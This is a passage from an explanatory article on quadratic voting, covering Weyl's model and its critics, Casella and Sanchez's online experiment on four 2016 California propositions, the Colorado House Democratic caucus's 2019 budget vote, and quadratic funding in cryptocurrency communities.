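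In Weyl's model, people who misjudge their influence or enjoy expressing an opinion still buy more votes when they care more. Kaplow and Kominers doubt this. The laboratory evidence favours Weyl, but it comes from small groups, where votes matter enough for people to think about how many to buy. Replacing money with an allowance of voice credits might help in large elections, since the credits have no other use and nobody has a reason to hold them back. With only one issue on the ballot, though, everyone would spend the whole allowance, and the result would be an ordinary majority vote.

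### The California propositions

Casella and Sanchez compared quadratic voting with storable votes. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them about four proposals for the state's November ballot. The proposals concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each mattered to them.

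About half of them received one bonus vote to add to any proposal. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they chose between four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and a single vote of weight 2. These weights are close to what four voice credits would buy if a person divided them equally among the chosen proposals. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised that for each proposal that passed, they would give 250 dollars to an organisation supporting it.

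Neither system changed the result of any proposal. To find out how often they might, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from the participants in each half of the sample. They measured each system's gain over random decisions as a share of the largest possible gain, using the points as a measure of utility. On the votes people actually cast, storable votes recovered 29 per cent of the gain that majority rule missed, and quadratic voting recovered 64 per cent. But the two halves differed by chance in how well majority rule worked, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the two systems.

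To compare the systems directly, they combined the two halves and simulated how people would vote under each, using several models of behaviour. The table gives the averages.

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least once | – | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those electorates with lower total utility than under majority rule | – | 14% | 13% |

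The differences in the first row are not statistically significant. Quadratic voting let minorities win more often, but many of the extra victories brought only small gains. Participants also concentrated their votes too much. Forty per cent chose the single heavy vote, when in theory only 24 per cent should have. Adding a regular vote on every proposal improved the results but made quadratic voting more like storable votes, which are simpler.

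The study's results are encouraging for both systems, which did better than majority rule on average even when people used their votes imperfectly. They are weaker evidence about large elections, because each simulated electorate had only about 300 or 600 voters. Because the points were a fixed budget, the measure of utility also assumes that everyone has the same total at stake, the assumption most favourable to voice credits.

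### Quadratic voting in use

In 2019 the Democratic caucus in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting with voice credits to help set its budget priorities. Eguia and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the caucus had 40 million dollars to allocate and 120 million dollars in requests. Credits suit this kind of vote well because members consider many proposals at once and each has the same number of credits. The vote shows that a legislature can run such a system, but it doesn't show whether the caucus chose the best proposals, because nobody can observe how much the legislators valued each one.

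Pollsters have also used quadratic voting to measure how much people care about different issues. Lalley and Weyl report that the first studies found significant improvements over existing survey methods. According to the encyclopedia entry *Quadratic Voting*, cryptocurrency communities have tried a related scheme called quadratic funding. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of people's donations, and a sponsor pays the difference. A hundred donations of 1 dollar bring a project 10,000 dollars, while a single donation of 100 dollars brings it only 100. Donors therefore have a strong incentive to split one donation among false names.

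In 2018, Lalley and Weyl themselves called binding uses in politics and corporate governance "far more speculative" and advised against them until there had been further experiments on a smaller scale.
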